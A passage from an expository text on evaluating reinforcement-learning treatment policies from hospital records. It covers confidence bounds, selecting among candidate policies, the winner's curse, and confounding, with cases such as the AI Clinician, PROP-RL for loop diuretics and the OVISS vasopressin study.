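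With the three invented patients, about a quarter of the new data sets would contain A but not B and give +1, and another quarter would contain B but not A and give −1. The 95 percent interval would therefore cover the whole range of possible values, which is appropriate because three such patients provide so little information.

The bootstrap works less well when the important patients are missing from the data. If only one patient in 1,000 gets the recommended treatment, a data set of 500 patients may well include none, and resampling it will never produce one. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a version that draws new data from a fitted model. In two simulated problems, this version did better than two other bootstrap methods when data were scarce, but it still requires overlap.

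Published intervals can also leave out important sources of error. Pei and colleagues kept their fitted models fixed, so their intervals exclude the variation that retraining would cause. They also kept the number of deaths the same in every new data set. Their interval for the doctors' policy runs from 0.644 to 0.691, or about 0.02 on either side. With 500 patients and 15 percent mortality, chance variation in the number of deaths alone would require about 0.06 on either side.

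*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, suggests that a policy is safe to deploy if its interval is narrow and centered above the behavior policy's value. This is too generous for medical records, because a narrow interval shows only that the method gives nearly the same answer each time. FQE's interval for the random sepsis policy, for example, was very narrow, from 0.379 to 0.411. Dutta and colleagues recommend reporting intervals for all methods and using simulations to check how often they contain the true value. A 95 percent interval should contain it about 95 percent of the time.

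Before a trial, the most important question is how bad the policy could be. A *high-confidence lower bound* is a number L, calculated from the data, that satisfies

$$P\left(L \le J(\pi)\right) \ge 1 - \delta$$

With δ = 0.05, at most one data set in 20 would produce a lower bound L above the policy's true value. A cautious research group could require L to exceed the value of current care before considering a trial.

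The simplest such bound for importance sampling comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability. If the total reward runs from 0 for death to 1 for survival, and no weight can exceed w<sub>max</sub>, then

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i G_i - w_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

In the ten-decision example, w<sub>max</sub> is 1,024 and n is 10,000, so the bound is 12.5 below the estimate on a scale only 1 wide. Reducing the gap to 0.05 would take about 630 million episodes. More refined bounds require fewer episodes, but *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) notes that the variance of importance sampling estimates grows exponentially with episode length.

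The same paper contrasts bounds that hold without false assumptions with bootstrap intervals, which are approximate but often more practical. The stricter bounds require the exact probabilities with which the recorded treatments were chosen. The HeartSteps developers knew these probabilities because they set them. Hospital doctors do not choose treatments with stated probabilities, so researchers have to estimate the probabilities, and the bounds are then guaranteed only if those estimates are right.

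## Choosing among candidate policies without trying them

Estimates from past records are often too rough to show how many patients a policy would save. A research group with 96 candidate policies may still be able to use these estimates to choose the best one, because that only requires a roughly correct ranking.

### Split, train, score, select

Tang and Wiens adapted the procedure that developers use in ordinary machine learning:

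1. Divide the patients at random into a training set and a validation set.
2. Train one candidate policy on the training set for each combination of settings.
3. Estimate every candidate's value on the validation set with the same OPE method.
4. Select the candidate with the highest estimate.

The separate validation set guards against overfitting. Tang and Wiens found that most medical studies had fixed their settings in advance instead of using a validation set to choose them.

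They judged each OPE method by two measures. *Rank correlation* compares the order of the estimates with the order of the true values. It is 1 if the orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. *Regret* is the true value lost by choosing the candidate with the highest estimate:

$$\text{Regret} = \max_k J(\pi_k) - J(\pi_{\hat{k}}), \qquad \hat{k} = \arg\max_k \hat{J}(\pi_k)$$

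Estimates can score well on both measures without being accurate. Suppose three policies have true values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Estimates of −0.4, −0.2 and 0 are each 0.5 too low, but they rank the policies correctly, so the rank correlation is 1 and the regret is 0. Estimates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3 are closer to the truth, but they rank the second policy highest, and choosing it gives a regret of 0.2.

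### 96 policies in a simulated hospital

Nobody knows the true values of policies learned from real records, so Tang and Wiens used a sepsis simulator adapted from earlier work by Oberst and Sontag. Each simulated patient has a heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen level and blood sugar, and one patient in five has diabetes. At each decision the policy turns antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation on or off, which gives eight possible actions.

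The treatments work with fixed probabilities. A vasopressor returns low blood pressure to normal 70 percent of the time in a patient without diabetes. In a patient with diabetes, it does so 50 percent of the time, raises it too high 40 percent of the time, and may also raise blood sugar. A patient dies (reward −1) when three or more of the four measurements are abnormal, and goes home (reward +1) when all four are normal and all treatments have stopped.

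The simulated doctors chose among the eight actions at random. Tang and Wiens generated 10,000 training episodes and 10,000 validation episodes, each with at most 20 decisions. They trained the 96 candidates and scored them with four OPE methods. Because they knew the simulator's probabilities, they could also calculate each policy's true value exactly. They repeated the experiment ten times with new data.

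| Score used to rank the candidates | Average rank correlation with true value |
|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 |
| WIS | 0.74 |
| Learned model of the patient | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust, using FQE | 0.64 |
| The learner's own value estimates | Below 0.3 |

The last row shows why a separate evaluation is necessary. The network with the highest predictions may be the one that overestimates most. Ranking candidates by the prediction error that training minimizes worked just as badly.

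WIS ranked the policies fairly well even though its estimates were poor. Its estimates for policies with a true value above zero ranged over almost the whole scale, but it mostly separated these policies from those with a value below zero. The doubly robust method ranked policies worse than either of the methods it combines. Tang and Wiens suggest several possible reasons, including limited data and errors in the estimated behavior policy.

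FQE and WIS also had the lowest regret. The doubly robust method sometimes selected a policy with a regret above 0.5, which, ignoring discounting, means more than 25 extra deaths per 100 patients. The OPE methods were better at producing a shortlist than at picking a single policy. Each method's five highest-scoring candidates nearly always included one about as good as the best of the 96.

### A cheap method first, then an accurate one

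Because FQE is so expensive to run on every candidate, Tang and Wiens proposed *two-stage selection*, in which WIS ranks all 96 candidates and FQE then ranks only the top 24. With 20 rounds of FQE per candidate, the numbers of models to fit are:

| Procedure | Models to fit |
|---|---|
| WIS on all 96 | 1 |
| Learned model of the patient | 2, plus new simulations for each candidate |
| FQE on all 96 | 1,920 |
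| WIS on all 96, then FQE on 24 | 481 |

Two-stage selection had about the same regret as FQE alone, or less, with roughly a quarter of the computation. Where it reduced regret, this was probably because it selects a bad policy only if both methods overestimate that policy's value. Averaging the two methods' scores or rankings also worked well, but it requires running FQE on every candidate.

WIS might discard the best candidate in the first stage. Tang and Wiens calculated how often this would happen if the first stage were random. By their formula, a random cut from 96 candidates to 24 keeps the best one only 25 percent of the time, but it keeps at least one of the best five 77 percent of the time and at least one of the best ten 95 percent. WIS did better than random, so at least one good candidate will very probably survive the cut.

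### How well the result might transfer to real hospitals

Tang and Wiens also tried less favorable validation data. Regret generally rose with fewer validation patients. With 1,000 episodes or more, two-stage selection matched FQE, but with 500 it did not always do so. When they replaced the random doctors with nearly optimal ones who acted at random one time in ten, regret rose slightly. Mixing the two kinds of doctors caused little trouble, even for WIS, which assumed a single behavior policy.

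These tests changed only the validation data. The candidate policies had still learned from doctors who acted at random, so their training records covered the treatments far more evenly than hospital records do. Even the nearly optimal doctors gave each of the eight treatments at least 1.25 percent of the time, whereas real doctors almost never leave a patient in shock untreated.

Doctors who act at random also cause no confounding, because they do not treat sicker patients more aggressively. Tang and Wiens acknowledge that their simulator has few treatments, short episodes, and no missing data or measurement errors, and that the results may not carry over to real records. The correlation of 0.89 therefore shows how well FQE can work under good conditions. Nobody can calculate the same figure for a real hospital, because the true values there are unknown.

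### Why the winner's score is too high

Selecting the highest estimate also selects for luck. Suppose all 96 policies are equally good, with true value J, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of 96 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.49, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_k \hat{J}(\pi_k)\right] \approx J + 0.1 \times 2.49 \approx J + 0.25$$

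On a scale from −1 for death to +1 for survival, without discounting, 0.25 corresponds to 12.5 percentage points of mortality. If 30 percent of patients would die under every policy, the winner would appear to have a mortality of about 17.5 percent.

With ten candidate policies, the top score would be about 0.15 too high, and with 1,000 it would be about 0.32 too high. The size of the errors matters more than the number of candidates. Halving the errors halves the overestimate, but usually requires four times as many patients.

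Real candidates are evaluated on the same validation patients, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation were 0.75, the inflation would fall to about 0.12, because an error that all candidates share does not affect which one is chosen. The inflation is also smaller if one candidate really is much better than the rest.

Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomized experiments, points out that regret depends only on which option is selected, not on its estimated value. Picking the option with the highest estimate can therefore be a good way to choose even when that estimate is misleading. In the example with 96 equal policies, the regret is zero, but the winner's score is 0.25 too high.

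### A test set that nobody has touched

To find out how good the winner is, researchers need a third group of patients, the test set, that they haven't used to train policies or choose among them. The luck that helped the policy win on the validation patients does not carry over to new ones, so the inflation disappears on average. This works only once, because if researchers are disappointed by the result and go back for another candidate, they are using the test set for selection, and the next winner's score will again tend to be too high.

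In their sepsis study, Pei and colleagues divided the patients into training, validation and test groups. They fitted models of the doctors' behavior on the training patients and chose among those models on the validation patients, using no test outcomes for either step. They also kept the fitted Q evaluation (FQE) networks separate from the network that selects treatments, so that they did not evaluate the policy with the same network that had shaped it.

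Evaluating a policy on data from new patients does not remove every kind of bias. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that reweighting the test outcomes avoids the winner's curse if the policy's developers have not used those outcomes. But *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) finds that evaluation with a predictive model stays biased even if researchers develop and evaluate the policy on separate data.

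Using separate data to evaluate a policy does not help if the model used to learn the policy and the model used to evaluate it share a systematic error. Suppose neither model includes frailty, and doctors gave a certain drug mostly to robust patients. Both models will overestimate the drug's benefit, so the policy will recommend it too often and the evaluation will overestimate how well the policy works. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) and learned models of the patient have this weakness too.

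Holding out a test set also leaves fewer patients for training. Some researchers avoid this by dividing the data into parts, called folds, and rotating which are used for training and which for testing. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026), a benchmark from outside medicine, warns that refitting only the evaluation models for each fold is not enough if the policy was optimized on all the data. Researchers have to learn the policy again for each fold too. This gives them an estimate of how well the learning procedure performs, which may differ from the value of the policy they plan to use.

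### The evaluation has settings of its own

Lee, Tucker and colleagues object in *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that a simple use of off-policy evaluation (OPE) "just shifts the burden of model selection to the OPE estimator". Someone still has to choose the network size and number of rounds for fitted Q evaluation, and the amount of softening for weighted importance sampling. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that tuning these settings typically requires information from outside the fixed records.

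Part of the problem is manageable for WIS because the records contain the doctors' actual choices, so researchers can check a model of the doctors' behavior as they would any other classifier. But a change that seems to improve the model can also cause problems. When Luo and colleagues used a standard technique to bring the model's probabilities closer to observed frequencies, the largest importance weights became even larger.

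FQE is harder to check because the records do not contain the quantity it estimates. Tang and Wiens found that both methods had low regret over a reasonable range of settings, but they tested this in only one simulator.

Repeatedly splitting the records into training and validation halves makes the choice of policy depend less on any one split. In *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (2022), Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues showed that the same policy can get very different scores on different subsets of patients. If good outcomes are rare, a single split may leave too few of them in the training half to learn from, or too few in the validation half to recognize a good policy.

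Their method is called Split-Select-Retrain. It divides the data in half at random several times, trains a policy with each combination of settings on every training half, and averages the validation scores. The combination with the highest average wins, and the researchers use it to train a final policy on all the data. They tested up to 540 combinations of algorithm and settings on a sepsis simulator in which part of the patient's condition is hidden. With 1,000 patients, the true values of the final policies were:

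| How the settings were chosen | True value |
|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation | −1.92 |
| Two-fold cross-validation | 0.74 |
| Two random splits | 2.40 |
| Five random splits | 6.75 |
| Optimal policy, for comparison | 7.86 |

A single split did worst. Five-fold cross-validation, a standard choice in ordinary machine learning, did badly because each validation set had only 200 patients. Validating on one patient at a time does not work with weighted importance sampling (WIS), because the patient's weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out. The estimate is then just the patient's recorded outcome, whatever the policy recommends.

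The advantage of repeated splitting shrank as the data grew, but remained with 5,000 patients. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not accurately estimate the final policy's value, because retraining uses all the data. A group that wants such an estimate has to set test patients aside before it starts.

Lee, Tucker and colleagues took a theoretical approach with ModBE, an algorithm that starts with the smallest network and checks whether a larger one can predict the same targets much better on held-out data. If so, it moves to the next size. The networks must share targets because each normally produces its own, and errors measured against different targets can't be compared.

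They proved that the regret, measured here against the best possible policy, shrinks at the same rate as if someone had revealed the right network size in advance. With four times as much data, the bound on regret is half as large. But the bound also grows with a measure of how poorly the records cover what a policy might do:

$$C = \sup_{\pi,s,a} \frac{\text{probability of reaching } s \text{ and giving } a \text{ under } \pi}{\text{probability of } s \text{ and } a \text{ in the records}}$$

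If a policy could give a treatment that doctors never gave to such patients, the denominator is zero and the guarantee is worthless. ModBE also needs a series of models in which each larger one includes the smaller ones, and it does not choose other settings such as the learning rate. Lee and colleagues tested it on simple simulated control problems, not medical ones.

*Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) proposes new algorithms for this problem and a protocol for comparing them. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) addresses the same problem.

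### Choosing by the lower confidence limit

*Pessimistic selection* takes into account how uncertain each estimate is. For every candidate, researchers calculate a lower confidence limit, and they select the candidate with the highest one:

$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_k \left[\hat{J}(\pi_k) - z \cdot \text{SE}_k\right]$$

Here SE is the standard error of the estimate and z sets the degree of caution. Suppose policy A has an estimated value of 0.60 with a standard error of 0.15, and policy B has 0.50 with a standard error of 0.03. Ordinary selection picks A because its estimate is higher. With z = 1.96, pessimistic selection picks B because its lower limit is about 0.44, compared with about 0.31 for A.

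Yang, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Pessimistic Model Selection for Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the limits in stages. They train each candidate on the first part of the records, evaluate it on the next part, add that part to the training data and repeat. They used 20 parts in their experiments, so the method takes much more computation than training each candidate once.

They compared 70 candidate policies on a navigation game. Their method's estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with the true values, compared with 0.82 for FQE, 0.76 for WIS and 0.61 for a learned model. Only the pessimistic method selected the best policy. It also did well on five other games and simulated control tasks, but none of the six tasks was medical.

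The theory behind the basic method assumes that every candidate would approach the optimal policy with enough data. That is unrealistic for some of Tang and Wiens's candidates, which were trained for only one or two iterations and could not take the whole illness into account. Yang and colleagues offer two refinements that relax the assumption.

The guarantee also weakens as the number of candidates grows. If each confidence interval has an error rate of α, the guarantee for K candidates holds with probability at least 1 − Kα. In the experiments, α was 0.01 and K was 70, so the guaranteed probability was only 30 percent. A 95 percent guarantee for 96 candidates requires an α of about 0.0005, which puts each interval's lower limit about 3.5 standard errors below the estimate.

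Ordinary 95 percent intervals are too narrow for a policy chosen because it scored highest. In the example with 96 equal policies, the winner's score is 0.25 too high on average and its lower limit is only 0.20 below the score, so even the lower limit is typically above the true value. Standard errors measure only random error, so confounding can also give a policy a high lower limit.

### Keeping candidates close to recorded practice

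Selection is easier if the candidates do not depend on treatments that the records barely cover. *Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) discourages such treatments during training by adding a penalty to the network's usual error:

$$\text{Loss} = \text{usual error} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - Q(s, a_{\text{recorded}})\right]$$

The penalty grows when the network gives a high value to treatments other than the one in the record. Suppose doctors always gave a treatment with an estimated value of 0.5, and the network extrapolates a value of 0.9 for one they never gave. The penalty, before multiplying by λ, is about 0.91. Lowering the untried treatment's value to 0.1 would reduce the penalty to 0.51, and there are no recorded outcomes for that treatment to raise its value again. A treatment that doctors often gave with good results keeps a high value because the recorded outcomes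 support it.

*A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses CQL for this reason. In *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (2025), CQL scored 0.883 with WIS under one weighting of survival against length of stay, while a learner without CQL's penalty scored 0.664. A policy trained only to imitate clinicians scored higher than both, at 0.904.

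*Batch-constrained Q-learning* (BCQ) bars rare treatments altogether. In a simple version, the policy may choose only treatments that doctors gave to at least, say, 5 percent of similar patients. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients on the usual treatment and ten on each of five unusual ones, every unusual treatment would fall below the threshold, even if its ten patients happened to do well. The policy can therefore never recommend a rare treatment that really is better, although records of only ten patients could hardly have shown that it was.

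Shengpu Tang, Wiens and colleagues, like Gottesman and colleagues, proposed letting clinicians choose among several recommended treatments. In their 2020 version, the policy offers a set of treatments with nearly equal estimated values, so small errors in the estimates matter less. If the set includes the doctors' choice 80 percent of the time, about 180 of 10,000 episodes will match the policy at all 18 decisions. With a single recommendation that matches half the time, practically none will. The estimate of the policy's value then applies to doctors who choose within the set much as they did before.

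### A complete pipeline for diuretics

*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* combines many of these safeguards in a pipeline called PROP-RL, whose developers include Tang and Wiens. Loop diuretics help patients with fluid in their lungs by making the body excrete salt and water, but doctors disagree about when to start and stop them. The researchers used records of 36,570 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine of adults who needed extra oxygen on the first day. The policy determines once a day, for up to eight days, whether to give the drug.

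They set aside all 6,805 hospitalizations from 2019 as a test set and developed the policy on the 29,765 from 2015 to 2018. The pipeline then had these steps:

1. Divide the development data into training and validation sets in ten different ways.
2. Group patients into states, with the number of groups (20 to 160) as one of the settings to choose.
3. Train policies that avoid treatments clinicians rarely gave, using BCQ, and that also avoid poorly known combinations of state and treatment.
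4. Score the policies with WIS, reject any whose effective sample size is below 10 percent of the validation set, and average the scores over the ten divisions.
5. Retrain on all the development data with the best settings, then evaluate the result on the 2019 patients.

The policy also leaves the decision to clinicians in states where the choice seems to make little difference, which was 36 of the 60 states in the final version. In 22 others it recommended what most clinicians already did. It went against the majority in only two states, where it always recommended the drug and clinicians had given it about a third of the time. Patients in these two states were slightly older than average, with mildly impaired kidneys and often signs of excess fluid.

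On the 2019 patients, estimated mortality was 5.70 percent under the policy and 6.22 percent under the clinicians. The 95 percent interval for this 0.52-point reduction runs from −0.03 to 1.05 points, so it just includes no benefit. The reported P value of 0.03 comes from a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement. Among the 2,152 hospitalizations that passed through either of the two disputed states, estimated mortality was 2.22 percent under the policy and 3.80 percent under the clinicians, and the interval for the reduction runs from 0.38 to 2.75 points.

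Both results correspond to about 35 fewer deaths, so nearly all the estimated benefit seems to come from patients who passed through those two states. That gives doctors a specific recommendation to examine and perhaps test. It also means the benefit could disappear if the clinicians who withheld the drug in those states had a good reason that the records do not show.

The effective sample size was 3,168, or 47 percent of the test set, compared with less than 1 percent in the sepsis studies. The policy has only two possible actions, makes at most eight decisions and often defers to clinicians, so many more of the recorded episodes are useful. When the researchers removed parts of the pipeline, the worst policy they obtained did much less well:

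| Version of the pipeline | Worst estimated mortality |
|---|---|
| Never defers to clinicians | No policy had a large enough effective sample size |
| Defers, one data split, one definition of the states | 7.46% |
| Defers, one data split, several definitions | 6.24% |
| Defers, several data splits, one definition | 6.00% |
| Full pipeline | 5.70% |

The comparison somewhat favors the full pipeline, because the table reports a single policy for it but the worst of several for the reduced versions. Still, the first row shows how much the result depends on deferring to clinicians. The researchers describe evaluation on past records as a preliminary step that can identify policies worth testing prospectively.

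### When a random policy outscores the doctors

PROP-RL compares its policy with the clinicians'. Luo and colleagues argue that researchers should also compare their policies with naive ones that should perform worse. On real sepsis records, they compared five naive rules, including random doses, no drugs and the maximum dose for everyone, with four reinforcement learning methods and a network that imitates doctors. They used nine measures, three rewards and 13 groups of patients.

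The table shows some of the results for the whole test set. The reward is based on an early-warning score for deterioration, so all values are negative and higher is better. The last column shows agreement with the doctors' actual choices, from 0 to 1.

| Policy | WIS | Doubly robust | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 | 0.20 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 | 0.20 |
| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −0.19 | 0.02 |
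| Imitation of doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 | 0.31 |
| Deep Q-network (no safeguards) | −3.79 | −0.14 | 0.06 |
| CQL | −4.10 | −0.71 | 0.33 |
| BCQ | −4.58 | −1.54 | 0.23 |
| Implicit Q-learning | −5.83 | −0.51 | 0.34 |

The doctors' own care had a value of −4.39. Random doses scored higher than that under WIS, and every policy in the table, including no drugs and maximum doses, scored higher under the doubly robust estimate. These results are not credible, and the learned policies' high scores come from the same calculations.

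Which learned policy looks best also depends on the measure. The deep Q-network had the highest score of the four with both OPE methods but almost never matched doctors' choices. Implicit Q-learning, another method designed to avoid unsupported treatments, matched them most often and had the worst WIS score. BCQ and the no-drugs rule had identical WIS scores, probably because the same few patients carried most of the weight in both estimates.

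The deep Q-network ranked first most often with the early-warning reward, and CQL ranked first most often with a reward for survival alone. With a reward based on organ failure, imitation of doctors ranked first more often than any reinforcement learning method.

Learned policies did better in some subgroups. Among patients whose risk fell quickly but fluctuated a lot, CQL had a WIS score of −1.90, compared with −3.01 for imitation and −3.41 for the doctors. But this was one of 12 subgroups, so the best result among them is likely to be inflated, like the best score among 96 policies. Luo and colleagues also defined the subgroups by how patients' risk changed during treatment, which a doctor cannot know at the start.

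*Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, finds that evaluation is still largely inconsistent across studies and calls for a standard benchmark. In *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021), researchers working on sepsis left out statistical off-policy evaluation because they considered it too unreliable.

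A less drastic safeguard is to score naive rules, such as giving random doses, with the same method used to rank the candidate policies. These rules take almost no effort to add, and a group can score them before it looks at any of its candidates. If the method scores random doses above the doctors' decisions, the group has no good reason to trust the method's ranking of its 96 policies.

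## Confounding: when severity of illness looks like a treatment effect

An evaluation method can score random doses below the doctors' care and still favor the wrong policy. Doctors treat patients according to how ill they are, and sicker patients die more often under any treatment. If the evaluation doesn't fully account for severity, it counts outcomes caused by the illness as effects of the treatment, which makes the treatment look better or worse than it is.

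### A useless drug at two hospitals

Suppose a drug has no effect, and 10 percent of mildly ill patients and 50 percent of severely ill patients die with or without it. Two hypothetical hospitals each treat 500 mildly ill and 500 severely ill patients. Doctors at Hospital A give the drug mainly to their sickest patients, while doctors at Hospital B think it is hard to tolerate and give it mainly to patients who seem strong enough.

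| Deaths | A, treated | A, untreated | B, treated | B, untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 10 of 100 | 40 of 400 | 40 of 400 | 10 of 100 |
| Severe illness | 200 of 400 | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 200 of 400 |
| All patients | 42% | 18% | 18% | 42% |

In the bottom row, the drug seems to more than double mortality at Hospital A and to cut it by more than half at Hospital B. The rows above show that it does neither. A researcher who knows how ill each patient was can compare treated and untreated patients within a row and get the right answer. Without that information, the researcher has only the bottom row, and adding more patients' records would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

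Hospital records usually contain blood pressure, laboratory results and organ failure scores, but often not what a doctor noticed at the bedside or whether a surgeon had already drained the infected tissue.

### Patients whose care matched the policy

Papers on learned policies often report that patients did better when their doctors happened to do what the policy recommends. This comparison can be misleading, for example when it is used on Hospital A's records to evaluate three policies for the useless drug. Exactly 30 percent of patients would die under any of the three.

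| Policy | Mortality when care matched | Mortality when care differed |
|---|---|---|
| Never give the drug | 18% | 42% |
| Give it only in severe illness | 30% | 30% |
| Always give it | 42% | 18% |

The comparison strongly favors never giving the drug, because most of the patients who went without it were only mildly ill. At Hospital B, it would favor always giving the drug.

Severity of illness can also confound comparisons of doses. Researchers often plot mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommends. The gap can be large only if the doctors gave a large dose or the policy recommended one, and both happen mostly in very sick patients. Mortality can therefore rise as the dose given moves further above or below the recommended dose, even if the dose doesn't affect survival.

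*Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that mortality was mostly lower when the doctors' decisions were close to the model's. The best-known result of this kind comes from the AI Clinician.

### The AI Clinician and its critics

Komorowski and colleagues developed the AI Clinician in 2018 on 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one teaching hospital, then tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. On a scale from −100 to +100, weighted importance sampling (WIS) gave the policy a value of 84.5 and the doctors 56.9. If we ignore discounting, that difference means almost 14 fewer deaths per 100 patients. About 16 in 100 of these patients had died in hospital, so the policy would have had to prevent most of those deaths. Komorowski and colleagues also noted that attempts to develop new sepsis treatments had uniformly failed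 to reduce mortality over the previous 10 to 15 years.

Doctors gave a vasopressor dose very close to the policy's recommendation 58 percent of the time, and a fluid dose close to the recommended fluid dose 36 percent of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose average doses matched the recommendations and rose as the gap widened in either direction. When the vasopressor doses differed, doctors had usually given less than the policy recommended.

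Imperial College London announced the agreement result to the public in Wighton's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, which quotes the senior author, Aldo Faisal, as saying that patients had a better chance of survival when the doctor's decision matched the system's. This accurately describes the records, but many readers would take it to mean that following the advice saves lives. The paper itself called for prospective evaluation in clinical trials.

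In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed to an odd result in the AI Clinician paper's own figures. The developers had built 500 versions of their model, and in most of them a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors. Jeter and colleagues suspected that the evaluation was leaving out the hard cases. If a patient dies despite vigorous treatment and the policy would have treated them differently, the death counts against the doctors but gets almost no weight in the policy's score.

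Weighting can correct for this only if the records contain similar patients who did receive the recommended treatment, and show how ill they were.

Jeter and colleagues did not yet have the original code, so they rebuilt the method with the records of 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors. About 40 percent of these patients had died. The best learned policy had an estimated value equivalent to 30 percent mortality. But when they plotted its advice for one patient, it recommended no treatment during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

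Komorowski and colleagues replied that one patient's chart proves little, especially when a different model, trained on a small and unusual group, produced it. The patient's own doctors had tolerated a very low pressure for more than ten hours, which suggests special circumstances. These are fair objections, and the reconstruction does not show that the AI Clinician would have withheld treatment from the same patient.

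Their answer about the no-drugs policy is less reassuring. They explained that its score came only from untreated patients, who were the healthiest. They added that the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave, so its score cannot come from the same patients. That is probably right, but other groups of low-risk patients could inflate the AI Clinician's score in the same way. Their explanation also implies that WIS failed to correct for severity in at least one case.

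The researchers defended the policy in two other ways. In 513 of the model's 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5 percent of the time, so most of the advice had some precedent in ordinary care. And when the researchers simulated patients under the doctors' policy, predicted mortality was 22.47 percent, compared with 22.5 percent in the records. This shows that the model reproduced the results of ordinary care, but it is much weaker evidence about a policy that departs from ordinary care. If the model has learned confounded relationships from the records, it will reproduce those too.

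Komorowski and colleagues also conceded that their agreement comparison was flawed because it averaged each patient's dose gaps over time. A patient who received a liter too much fluid and later a liter too little counted as a perfect match. Adding up the absolute gaps avoids that error, but the total grows with the length of treatment and the size of the doses, both of which depend on how ill the patient is. The researchers described the AI Clinician as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and accepted that it might have learned some incorrect decisions.

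### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

A more careful comparison adjusts for the differences in severity that appear in the records. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), known as the OVISS study, makes this adjustment. Vasopressin is a hormone that doctors often add when norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, does not raise blood pressure enough. The study's learned policy decides each hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to start vasopressin.

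The researchers trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on 628 more from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 others. In the outside hospitals, it recommended vasopressin for 87 percent of patients, whereas doctors had given it to 31 percent. It also tended to recommend starting the drug when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine.

The policy's average reward, estimated by WIS, was 31 higher than that of the doctors' care, with a 95 percent interval from 15 to 52. For the 628 California patients alone, the interval was −48 to 129, so that result could easily have been due to chance.

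For the agreement comparison, Kalimouttou and colleagues counted each hour as a match if the doctor did what the policy recommended, including not starting the drug yet. They gave more weight to decisions that were unusual for patients in that condition, to balance the recorded differences between matched and unmatched hours. The odds of dying in hospital were 19 percent lower when care matched (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

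The odds of needing dialysis or a similar kidney treatment were 53 percent lower in patients whose care matched the learned policy. Vasopressin may help the kidneys filter blood, so some benefit is plausible, but this is a very large effect for the timing of one drug. These patients may have been healthier in ways the adjustment missed.

*ABC’S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) lists what was missing from the OVISS data, including antibiotic treatment, bacterial cultures and whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. A team that starts vasopressin promptly may also be quick to give the right antibiotic. Some patients would then survive because of the antibiotic, but the comparison would make the timing of vasopressin look like the cause.

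### How strong would the missing factor have to be?

Researchers cannot adjust for something they did not record, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be to explain their result. The *E-value* does this. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

We can calculate the E-value for OVISS from its odds ratio of 0.81. When an outcome is common, the square root of the odds ratio reasonably approximates the risk ratio, which here gives √0.81 = 0.90. The formula takes a ratio above 1, so we use the inverse of 0.90, which is 1.11. The E-value is then 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46, the figure that Kalimouttou and colleagues report.

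Suppose the missing factor is a delay in giving an effective antibiotic. The delay could account for the whole result if it was 46 percent more common among patients whose care differed from the policy and also raised their risk of death by 46 percent. For the end of the interval nearest to no effect (an odds ratio of 0.91), the formula gives only 1.27, so increases of 27 percent could be enough to make the result statistically inconclusive. Murray and colleagues conclude that relatively small unrecorded differences could have influenced the findings.

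An E-value does not show whether such a factor exists. It also assumes that the adjustments for recorded factors are correct, so it does not account for errors in measuring severity or fitting the model.

OVISS included two *falsification tests*, which look for an effect where there should be none. OVISS first checked whether care that matched the learned policy predicted death in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour, and found that it did not. But this test could not detect confounding by severity, because sicker patients are no more likely to die in odd-numbered hours. The second, more useful test examined a fixed rule of starting vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock. Agreement with that rule did not predict lower mortality, as it probably would have if prompt care in general explained the main result.

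Other checks weakened the result. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 and its interval included 1, meaning no effect. The result also lost statistical significance with two-hour blocks and when every part of the reward had equal weight. Murray and colleagues note that equal weights make death less important, so that last check may underrate the policy. They also worry that in the original reward, many small gains, such as reductions in norepinephrine, can add up to more than the penalty for a death.

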